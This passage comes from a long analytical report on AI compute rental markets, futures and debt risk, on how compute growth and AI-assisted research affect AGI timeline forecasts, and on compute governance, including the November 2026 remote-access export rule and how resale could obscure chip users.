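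Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". If demand doesn't grow as fast as shipments, November's drop in compute prices could be the start of a longer fall.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to SemiAnalysis that there are now two markets, with rents still rising for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Musk has an interest in both claims, because SpaceX rents out large clusters and was looking for other companies' chips to run its Grok models so that it could use its own for training. The distinction is still plausible, because large, well-connected clusters are harder to build.

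### Would futures soften the fall?

As far as is publicly known, CME's compute futures had not started trading when shares and rents fell. If they had been available, a neocloud could have sold them in October and used the gains to replace some of its lost rent. Before borrowing, builders might also have seen low prices for 2027 and expected a glut.

How reliable that warning is depends on how much of the compute supply the market covers. If nearly all new chips go into private five-year contracts, an index of shorter leases can show a shortage even when a large amount of new supply is coming.

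Futures can also make a fall spread faster because traders borrow heavily to buy them. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 monthly B200 contracts at $6 an hour, covering 7.3 million GPU-hours worth $43.8 million. Assuming the exchange requires a 15% deposit, the trader puts down $6.6 million.

- Rents fall 9%: the trader loses $3.9 million, or 60% of the deposit.
- Rents fall 24%: the trader loses $10.5 million, or 160% of the deposit.

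As a trader's losses grow, the exchange demands more cash, and a trader who doesn't have it must sell other assets. If many traders sell the same assets, those assets fall in price, which leads to further demands for cash. Transformer calls this a margin spiral. In 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet such demands, which pushed bond prices down further and forced more sales.

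A cautious company can run into the same trouble when prices rise. If a neocloud had sold those 10,000 contracts at $6 and rents rose 48%, it would owe $21 million on them immediately but recover the money only later, through higher rents. A nickel producer that had sold futures faced this problem in March 2022, when the price soared and the London Metal Exchange suspended trading.

A shared index could also make many lenders act at the same time. If many loans allowed lenders to hold back a neocloud's cash when the index fell below a certain level, a single month's drop could affect dozens of borrowers, including some whose own rents had not fallen.

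Cont thinks the danger lies in the debt, with or without futures. Companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that current trends will continue, and if they don't, "somebody will pay the price". He thinks futures would only pass the losses on faster. CoreWeave's borrowing costs soared in the autumn of 2026 although compute futures played no part, which supports his view. Also, every dollar one trader loses on a future goes to another trader, whereas a lender's loss on a bad data centre can reflect money that builders have already spent. Futures could become a larger danger if trading grew to the trillions of dollars that Brett Harrison of Architect predicts.

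Frank Partnoy, the Berkeley law professor, is more concerned about who would hold the contracts. The contracts could pass the risk of falling rents to investors who can bear it, or to those who understand it least, such as members of the public who already lose money betting on cryptocurrencies. A pension fund with a small, long-term position might survive a bad month, while an individual who had borrowed to buy the same contracts might have to sell when prices are lowest.

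Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, compares the risk to AIG, the insurer whose losses threatened the world's largest banks in the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, a few companies are connected to many others. AIG had promised in private contracts to cover losses on mortgage debt, so regulated futures backed by collateral are a poor match. Broadcom's guarantee of $29 billion of debt on the chips leased to Anthropic is a closer match, because Broadcom has promised to pay if another company can't.

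Johnson says the CFTC can check whether an exchange holds enough capital. But since the CFTC doesn't oversee technology firms, it couldn't find out how many servers a neocloud has failed to rent out, or whether the neocloud has pledged the same servers as collateral twice.

### Enron and the fibre glut

Enron began trading bandwidth in 1999, while telecom companies were laying far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Enron's market never attracted enough independent traders to produce a reliable price, so it gave builders little warning of the glut. A compute index based on a small part of the market could also give little warning of a glut.

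In a glut, a large compute owner that had bought futures could try to support the index by leaving chips idle. Enron's electricity traders did something similar in California, where the shortages they engineered contributed to rolling blackouts for hundreds of thousands of people. Manipulating compute prices would be harder, because customers can send most inference work to another region when local chips are expensive. The owner of one of the few very large training clusters would have more power over prices.

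The telecom bust is a closer precedent for a fall in rents. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. New equipment also let existing fibres carry many more signals, which added to the excess capacity. An efficient AI model could add to a glut of chips in the same way.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, owned by the Singaporean state, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. A Hong Kong partner, Hutchison Whampoa, had withdrawn from the deal during an American national security review. Investors lost almost everything, but the cables stayed in use, and cheap bandwidth helped later internet companies.

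AI chips wouldn't stay useful for as long as the fibre did. Fibre can work for decades and costs little to leave unused, while chips use a lot of electricity and can lose most of their value in a few years. The buildings and power connections are more like the fibre, because a new owner can fill them with newer chips. Demand is stronger this time. Much of the new fibre had never carried traffic when the telecom companies failed, whereas even the H200s on the market in November 2026 had been in use.

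### Who ends up with the chips

Developers may suffer less from a bust than the cloud companies that rent to them. A developer can reduce its research spending within months by running fewer experiments, while a data centre built for inference needs years of paying customers to recover its cost. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research, so it could cut a lot. The cloud companies would be left with idle chips, and lower rents would make up for some of the developers' lost funding.

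Something like this happened on a small scale in November, when Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). SpaceX offered them to other customers at about $5 an hour each, $1.53 below the market rate. If it rents them all at that price for a year, it will earn about $670 million less than it would at the market rate. Anthropic may prefer newer chips, but SpaceX still had to find new customers.

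Most of the leading developers' commitments are less flexible. Under take-or-pay contracts like Anthropic's, running fewer experiments wouldn't save much money. If a developer couldn't pay, a cloud company might accept shares in the developer or exclusive rights to its models instead of cash. The cloud company would then gain more control over the developer even while losing money on its chips.

Hyperscalers could also buy chips and data centres from failing neoclouds. Their main advantage is cheaper borrowing. After the 30% fall in the earlier example, the chip earns $9,000 a year for four years. That income is worth about $31,200 to a buyer who borrows at 6% and $24,700 to one who borrows at 17%, which is roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in November. The first buyer can therefore bid 26% more for the same chip.

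This outcome is most likely if credit becomes scarce and lenders sell whole data centres quickly. Few startups could buy a 100-megawatt site, and a lender that wanted its money back wouldn't split the site up for them. The outcome is less likely if the hyperscalers are also short of cash. In late 2026 they were already borrowing to cover their investment, and their shareholders might object to buying more capacity in a glut.

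States could step in after private buyers stopped, as Singapore did with Global Crossing. A government might want to keep data centres on its own territory open, or might want cheap compute for its researchers and armed forces. American export controls would prevent Chinese buyers from getting many advanced chips, and security reviews could stop other foreign buyers from acquiring data centres in the United States. Governments would play a larger part if they regarded compute as strategic and could afford to spend more.

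Newcomers would gain most from a glut in which many owners competed for customers. SpaceX's price cuts brought its small customers' rates close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. 凤凰网 reports that buyers can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, and that this will help newer labs. That is more chips than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, and each is much faster. But at $10 an hour each, 20,000 would cost $1.75 billion a year, so a newcomer would still need a lot of money, or prices would have to fall much further.

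Startups may find it harder to raise money in a bust. If the rental price of compute halves, a startup can rent more than before only if its funding falls by less than half. A startup that raised its money before the fall and hadn't signed a long lease would be in the best position, because it could rent at the new price while the leaders were still paying the old one.

How much a fall in price helps newcomers also depends on its cause. If better chips cause it, newcomers can rent the old chips cheaply while the leaders move to the new ones. If a more efficient published method causes it, newcomers can train stronger models on the compute they can afford, though the leaders can use the method too. If Musk is right that only small clusters are getting cheaper, newcomers can run more experiments and serve more customers, but renting a frontier training cluster won't get much easier.

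Cheap chips wouldn't stay useful for long. Within a few years, newcomers would need the next generation, and there would be fewer places to rent it because of the projects cancelled during the bust. A hyperscaler or government that had kept building would own much of what was available.

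## How much a compute market could change AGI timelines

A compute market could bring AGI closer by getting more data centres built, or push it back if the debt used to fund them ends in a bust. The size of either effect depends on how much sooner AI reaches a given level of capability when developers have more compute.

### How compute becomes capability

A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data. It can also test more ideas in experiments, and those that work let later models learn more from each operation. Compute used for inference brings in money for more chips and runs the models that now do some of the research.

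Researchers often measure the result by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

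Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score. Most jobs also involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no computer can score, so even a very long time horizon wouldn't amount to AGI. But the record of time horizons goes back to 2019, so it can be compared with the growth of compute.

### A model of slower compute growth

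Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made that comparison. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experiment compute)^λ

In the first equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments produce faster progress, while β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve. Neither equation includes researchers, because the model assumes that compute, not labour, limits progress.

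If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles within months into steady growth at λ/β times the same rate. Suppose also that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles every 6.8 months. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

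The main result is that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Because growth compounds, halving the rate means that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The time horizon would then double every 13.6 months.

This holds only if γ stays constant. The argument for a constant γ is that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2018 or 2019 and 2025. The researchers reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips it used and what it paid. However, the steady trends don't prove that more compute caused longer time horizons, since OpenAI's staff and revenue also grew over the same years.

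As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but share the same algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the check covers only two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other tests, and the gains flatten slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

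The same data imply that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In these projections, compute growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

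| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because developers have to make more of the progress toward them after the slowdown begins. Diminishing returns lengthen these delays further, since each gain takes more compute than the last.

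The forecast depends less on the assumption about labour, at least when the labour is human. In one version of the model, the input to algorithmic research is about two-thirds labour and one-third compute. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she guessed 24 hours. By March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five hours for its predecessor less than three months earlier.

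METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than the forecast with no slowdown and about six years earlier than the forecast with a slowdown.

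A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. In the model, compute alone could explain this only if research compute grew almost 14-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. So something other than the amount of compute has contributed a lot.

One possible explanation for the faster progress is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth in time horizons had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figures showed no sign of that slowdown. The other obvious explanation is AI's own contribution to research.

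None of this tests the prediction about slowdowns, because OpenAI's compute growth wasn't projected to slow until about 2028. The forecast was wrong about the initial speed of progress, but slower compute growth could still reduce it.

Measurements of time horizons this long are uncertain. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more reliable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

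Equal percentage gains in time horizon also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend up to 2025 included that easier range, so part of the growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to compute may come from how METR measures difficulty.

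A more serious problem is that real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. One extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks inside the company, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The figure for real tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If AGI must do this messier work reliably, it may be further away than METR's chart suggests, which would leave more years in which compute growth could matter.

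### What cheaper finance would buy

If a futures market made lenders feel safer, companies could buy chips with cheaper loans. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and the owner pays for it in equal yearly amounts over five years. The interest rates are illustrative:

- Yearly payment at 12%: $40,000 × 0.12 ÷ (1 − 1.12^−5) = about $11,100
- Yearly payment at 9%: $40,000 × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09^−5) = about $10,280
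- Compute from the same budget: $11,100 ÷ $10,280 = 1.08, or 8% more

How much time this saves depends on how fast compute was growing anyway:

time saved in years = ln(1 + extra share of compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, an extra 8% puts a developer about three weeks (0.06 years) ahead of where it would otherwise be. That gain stays the same size, because the developer has 8% more compute in every later year too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability depends only on compute, so the developer's models would also reach a given time horizon about three weeks early once research had adjusted.

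Even three weeks is probably too high. A chip also needs electricity and a building, and lower interest rates on chip loans don't make those cheaper. If they cost $5,000 a year per chip, the same budget buys only 5% more compute, and the gain shrinks to about two weeks. The hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, already borrow at low rates or pay from profits. If the lower rate helped only the owners of the other 29%, total compute would rise by 2.3% and the gain would be about a week, and counting running costs would reduce it further.

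The calculation leaves out companies that can't borrow at any price, which may include neoclouds without a well-known customer. The 12% cost of capital doesn't apply to them. If futures persuaded lenders to finance these companies, the market would add whole data centres instead of making existing plans a little cheaper. On the generous assumption that every owner outside the five hyperscalers doubled its compute, the world's total would rise by 29%.

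| Extra compute | Time saved if compute grows 3.5-fold a year | Time saved if it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 29% | 2.4 months | 7.5 months |
| 100% | 6.6 months | 21 months |

So access to credit could matter more than its price. The table also shows that the same amount of extra compute saves more time when compute is growing slowly, because developers would otherwise wait longer for it.

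But lenders can finance only the chips that factories can make and the sites that have power. If chip production is fixed, 8% more money buys the same number of chips at prices 8% higher. If half of the extra money goes into higher prices, compute rises by about 4% and AGI arrives 11 days sooner. Epoch AI estimated that by May 2026, GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. High prices encourage chip-makers to expand, but new factories take years to build, and ASML can't quickly make many more of the machines they need. In a shortage, a better credit market would affect who gets the chips more than when AGI arrives.

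### The ceiling on developers' share

Frontier developers have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration of what happens next, the two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples.

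- After 2.5 years, they use about 40% of the world's compute.
- After five years, they use about 80%.
- Less than a year later, they would need more than all of it.

Before then, their growth has to slow to roughly the rate at which the world adds compute. They could reach the ceiling sooner, because other frontier developers also want a larger share, and recommendation systems and other services will still use some of the chips.

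To keep quadrupling after that, developers would need total investment in AI data centres and chips to more than double every year, even though each dollar buys more compute every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of investment in 2027. Doubling annually would take that to $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

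Whitfill and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of the effect. If research compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the doubling time for time horizons would lengthen from 6.8 months to 8.6. If it grew twofold, the doubling time would be 13.6 months. Epoch AI expects progress to continue even with flat investment, because companies would still add chips each year, the chips would improve, and researchers could find better ways to use them.

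Until developers reach this ceiling, renting lets OpenAI and Anthropic take over other companies' capacity, which speeds them up now but also uses up the remaining capacity sooner. After that, renting from other owners can no longer support faster growth, and a compute market could speed up frontier AI development only by getting more chips and power plants built.

### How long a crash would delay AGI

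AI progress may be unusually vulnerable to a financial crash because it has depended on spending that grows severalfold every few years, similar growth in the number of researchers, and the experiments that both make possible. A phone-maker that could not raise new investment could probably keep improving its phones using its profits. A frontier AI developer would fall behind its previous trend if its budget merely stopped growing. If its budget fell, the developer would have to cancel experiments as well as training runs, so algorithms would also improve more slowly.

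A crash might delay AGI only modestly, because share prices can fall much further than investment does. The hyperscalers have revenue from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services that doesn't depend on enthusiasm for AI. Companies also order chips and data centres years ahead, so compute would keep growing for a year or two after they cut their plans. In the meantime, better models could attract new customers and bring investors back.

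This was more reassuring a few years ago, when hyperscalers spent a smaller share of their revenue on data centres and borrowed less to do it. By late 2026, the five largest were borrowing to keep up their investment, though that autumn's fall in share prices hadn't stopped them.

The length of the delay would depend mainly on whether growth recovers. The examples below start with research compute growing threefold a year and assume that capability depends only on compute.

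| Growth of compute after the crash | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Twofold for one year, then threefold again | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold for two years, then threefold again | 15 months |
| 1.5-fold permanently, if AGI needs 10 times today's compute | 3.6 years |
| 1.5-fold permanently, if AGI needs 100 times today's compute | 7.2 years |

The last two delays depend on how far away AGI is, but the first two don't, as long as AGI arrives after growth recovers. Someone who expects a short crash and someone who expects a permanent slowdown can therefore agree about how compute affects AI but disagree by years about the delay. The delays would be shorter if investors made up for lost time after a crash, as they might if AI had kept becoming more useful.

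The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. In the third row, ten times as much compute comes with algorithms that are roughly ten times as efficient, a combined gain of 100-fold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute growth, developers would reach the same combined gain about three years after the crash instead of almost six. The crash would then delay AGI by about one year instead of 3.6. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether research can continue at full speed without a growing supply of chips.

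A crash can also change people's forecasts without changing the pace of research. If shares fell because customers found AI less useful than they had expected, that would be a reason to think AGI was further away. A fall caused by interest rates or local bans on data centres would be little evidence about how capable AI is, though it could still slow construction. Forecasters who adjust for both the evidence about AI and the slower construction risk counting the same bad news twice.

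### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without more chips. That assumption was reasonable when people did nearly all the research, but by autumn 2026 it had become the weakest part of the model.

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using information the company doesn't publish. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns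 that would stop the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model in August, the chance of this by November was less than 4%. The group then changed its forecasts sharply. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its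 AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods, which gave the following dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full forecasting model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
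| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on the same company's data. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the authors say METR's report influenced their views more than any other evidence. Those views have also changed a lot in one year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had been advancing at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the time, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold back progress, before counting any help from AI.

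Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the near future. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam's data count against this, because an AI that is reliable only on short pieces of real research may still need people to plan and check the work.

If AI can take over more of the research, compute growth may matter less, because the extra research would partly make up for having less compute. Suppose AI increased effective research labour tenfold a year, instead of the 1.6-fold growth of OpenAI's staff. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, halving the growth of compute would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 28%, compared with about 45% when only people do the research.

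That version assumes that researchers can always substitute labour for experiments, which may not be true. A thousand AI researchers could suggest far more ideas than a developer had the chips to test, and some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones. Experiments would then limit progress again, and each extra chip would become more valuable. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also need chips to run on, so a shortage of compute would reduce both their number and the experiments they could do.

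The best available estimate of how the different uses of compute compare comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling of deliberate delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) considers a six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic has announced, to a pretraining run (the first and usually longest stage of training). In the group's model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the six weeks, so the developer loses little of what it would have learned.

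Restricting the use of AI in research would have a much larger effect. The group modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use each improved model for research. If every developer followed the rule from January 2027, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day waiting period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The second is delayed more because slower research also slows the research that builds on it.

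Extra compute could have the same uneven effects in reverse. If it only let a developer start its next pretraining run a few weeks early, AGI might arrive days sooner. If it also supported more experiments and more AI researchers, the early gains would help produce later ones, and the total gain could exceed the three weeks in the finance example. Nobody has published a quantitative forecast of this effect for compute futures.

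The effect also depends on when AGI arrives. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the first superhuman AI researcher will run mostly on chips that companies have already installed or ordered. Futures that hadn't started trading by early December 2026 could hardly change that date, though they could affect how quickly companies build enough data centres to run millions of copies of it. If AGI instead takes until the mid-2030s, developers will probably have reached the ceiling on their share of compute. With compute growing only 1.5-fold a year, a market that raised the world's supply by 29% would bring AGI forward by more than seven months.

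## What a compute market does to public oversight

A government that wants to slow AI development, or keep it from a rival, has to find the people doing the work and be able to stop them. Many AI rules start with chips because, unlike ideas and software, chips can't be copied. A compute market affects how easily officials can see who is using the chips. It also ties the chips to contracts that somebody has to pay even if the work stops.

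### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument that most of these rules rely on. It identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Several of the 19 researchers who wrote it were at OpenAI at the time.

| Property | Why it helps | Where it falls short |
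|---|---|---|
| Detectability | 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, so large clusters are hard to hide | The building doesn't reveal which models run inside |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users | Cutting off a user doesn't take back a model they have already copied |
| Quantifiability | Officials can count chips and add up their speeds | Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do |
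| Concentrated supply | TSMC makes most advanced chips, using ASML's machines | New suppliers could appear |

The paper also covers the drawbacks. Monitoring what people run on rented chips could expose private data, and government records of every large cluster would attract spies. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute limit. By a rough estimate, they make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year.

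Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. If H100s rent for $2.35 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed, a training run costs about $26 million at the European threshold and $264 million at the Californian one.

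### Renting what export rules forbid buying

The American government makes most use of these properties in its export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company headquartered in China needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips, and guidance from May 2026 confirmed that this also applies to its subsidiaries abroad (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had allowed case-by-case approval of sales of H200-class chips to China, with a cap on volume and checks on remote users.

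Until November 2026, renting chips was largely exempt from export controls. The bureau concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore use chips in Malaysia by "simply renting what they can't buy", as Congressman Josh Gottheimer puts it in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill he introduced in June would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

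A much stronger rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

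- One H100: 989 × 16 = about 15,800 units
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- A year's rent at $2.35 an hour: about $15.6 million
- A year's work at a quarter of peak speed: about 5.9 × 10^24 operations

A cluster just below the threshold could train Marin's 535-billion-parameter model in about five months, but would need 17 years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore exempts small customers but requires a licence for anything close to a frontier cluster. Online shops and social media companies can still run their recommendation systems without a licence. Data centres that already serve customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

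The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, so a rule aimed at China may also concentrate Southeast Asian compute under the hyperscalers' control. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips worldwide, and it also covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, 2025, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

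Enforcement may be harder than writing the rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese customers computing time on chips in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, better records of chip use wouldn't have changed the decision, because officials already had suspicions and chose not to act on them.

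The rule could also change. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and one of several Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

### How trading hides users

The new rule depends on data centres knowing their customers, and resale makes that harder. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia leases 2,000 H100s to a software company in Singapore. The software company resells half of its hours through a marketplace to a consultancy buying for a developer in Shenzhen. The neocloud knows the software company, and the marketplace knows the consultancy, but only the consultancy knows who will use the chips.

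Neoclouds already sell through intermediaries. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at one intermediary, World Wide Technology, who describes taking perhaps 5% of a $45 million deal for a year's use of 1,000 chips. Such a company may know its customers better than the neocloud does, so an intermediary doesn't always make the user harder to identify, depending on whether it has to pass on what it knows.

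The rule covers indirect access and applies when a data centre's customers change after the original sale. But the licence requirement depends on what the parties know, so the bureau tries to prevent deliberate ignorance by requiring careful checks on customers, including who owns or controls them. Each resale still adds another company to check.

A buyer could also try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of a dozen unrelated data centres. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, so it would probably count a training run spread across all twelve as one. It might not add together data centres running separate experiments, or copies of a finished model serving different customers. The small lots sold on open markets suit these uses, so trading could most easily weaken the rule for them.

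Pooling many small machines could make training harder to detect, as Sastry and colleagues warned. Pluralis did its training run over the internet, which left no large building for an inspector to find. Decentralised runs are still far too small to hide frontier training.

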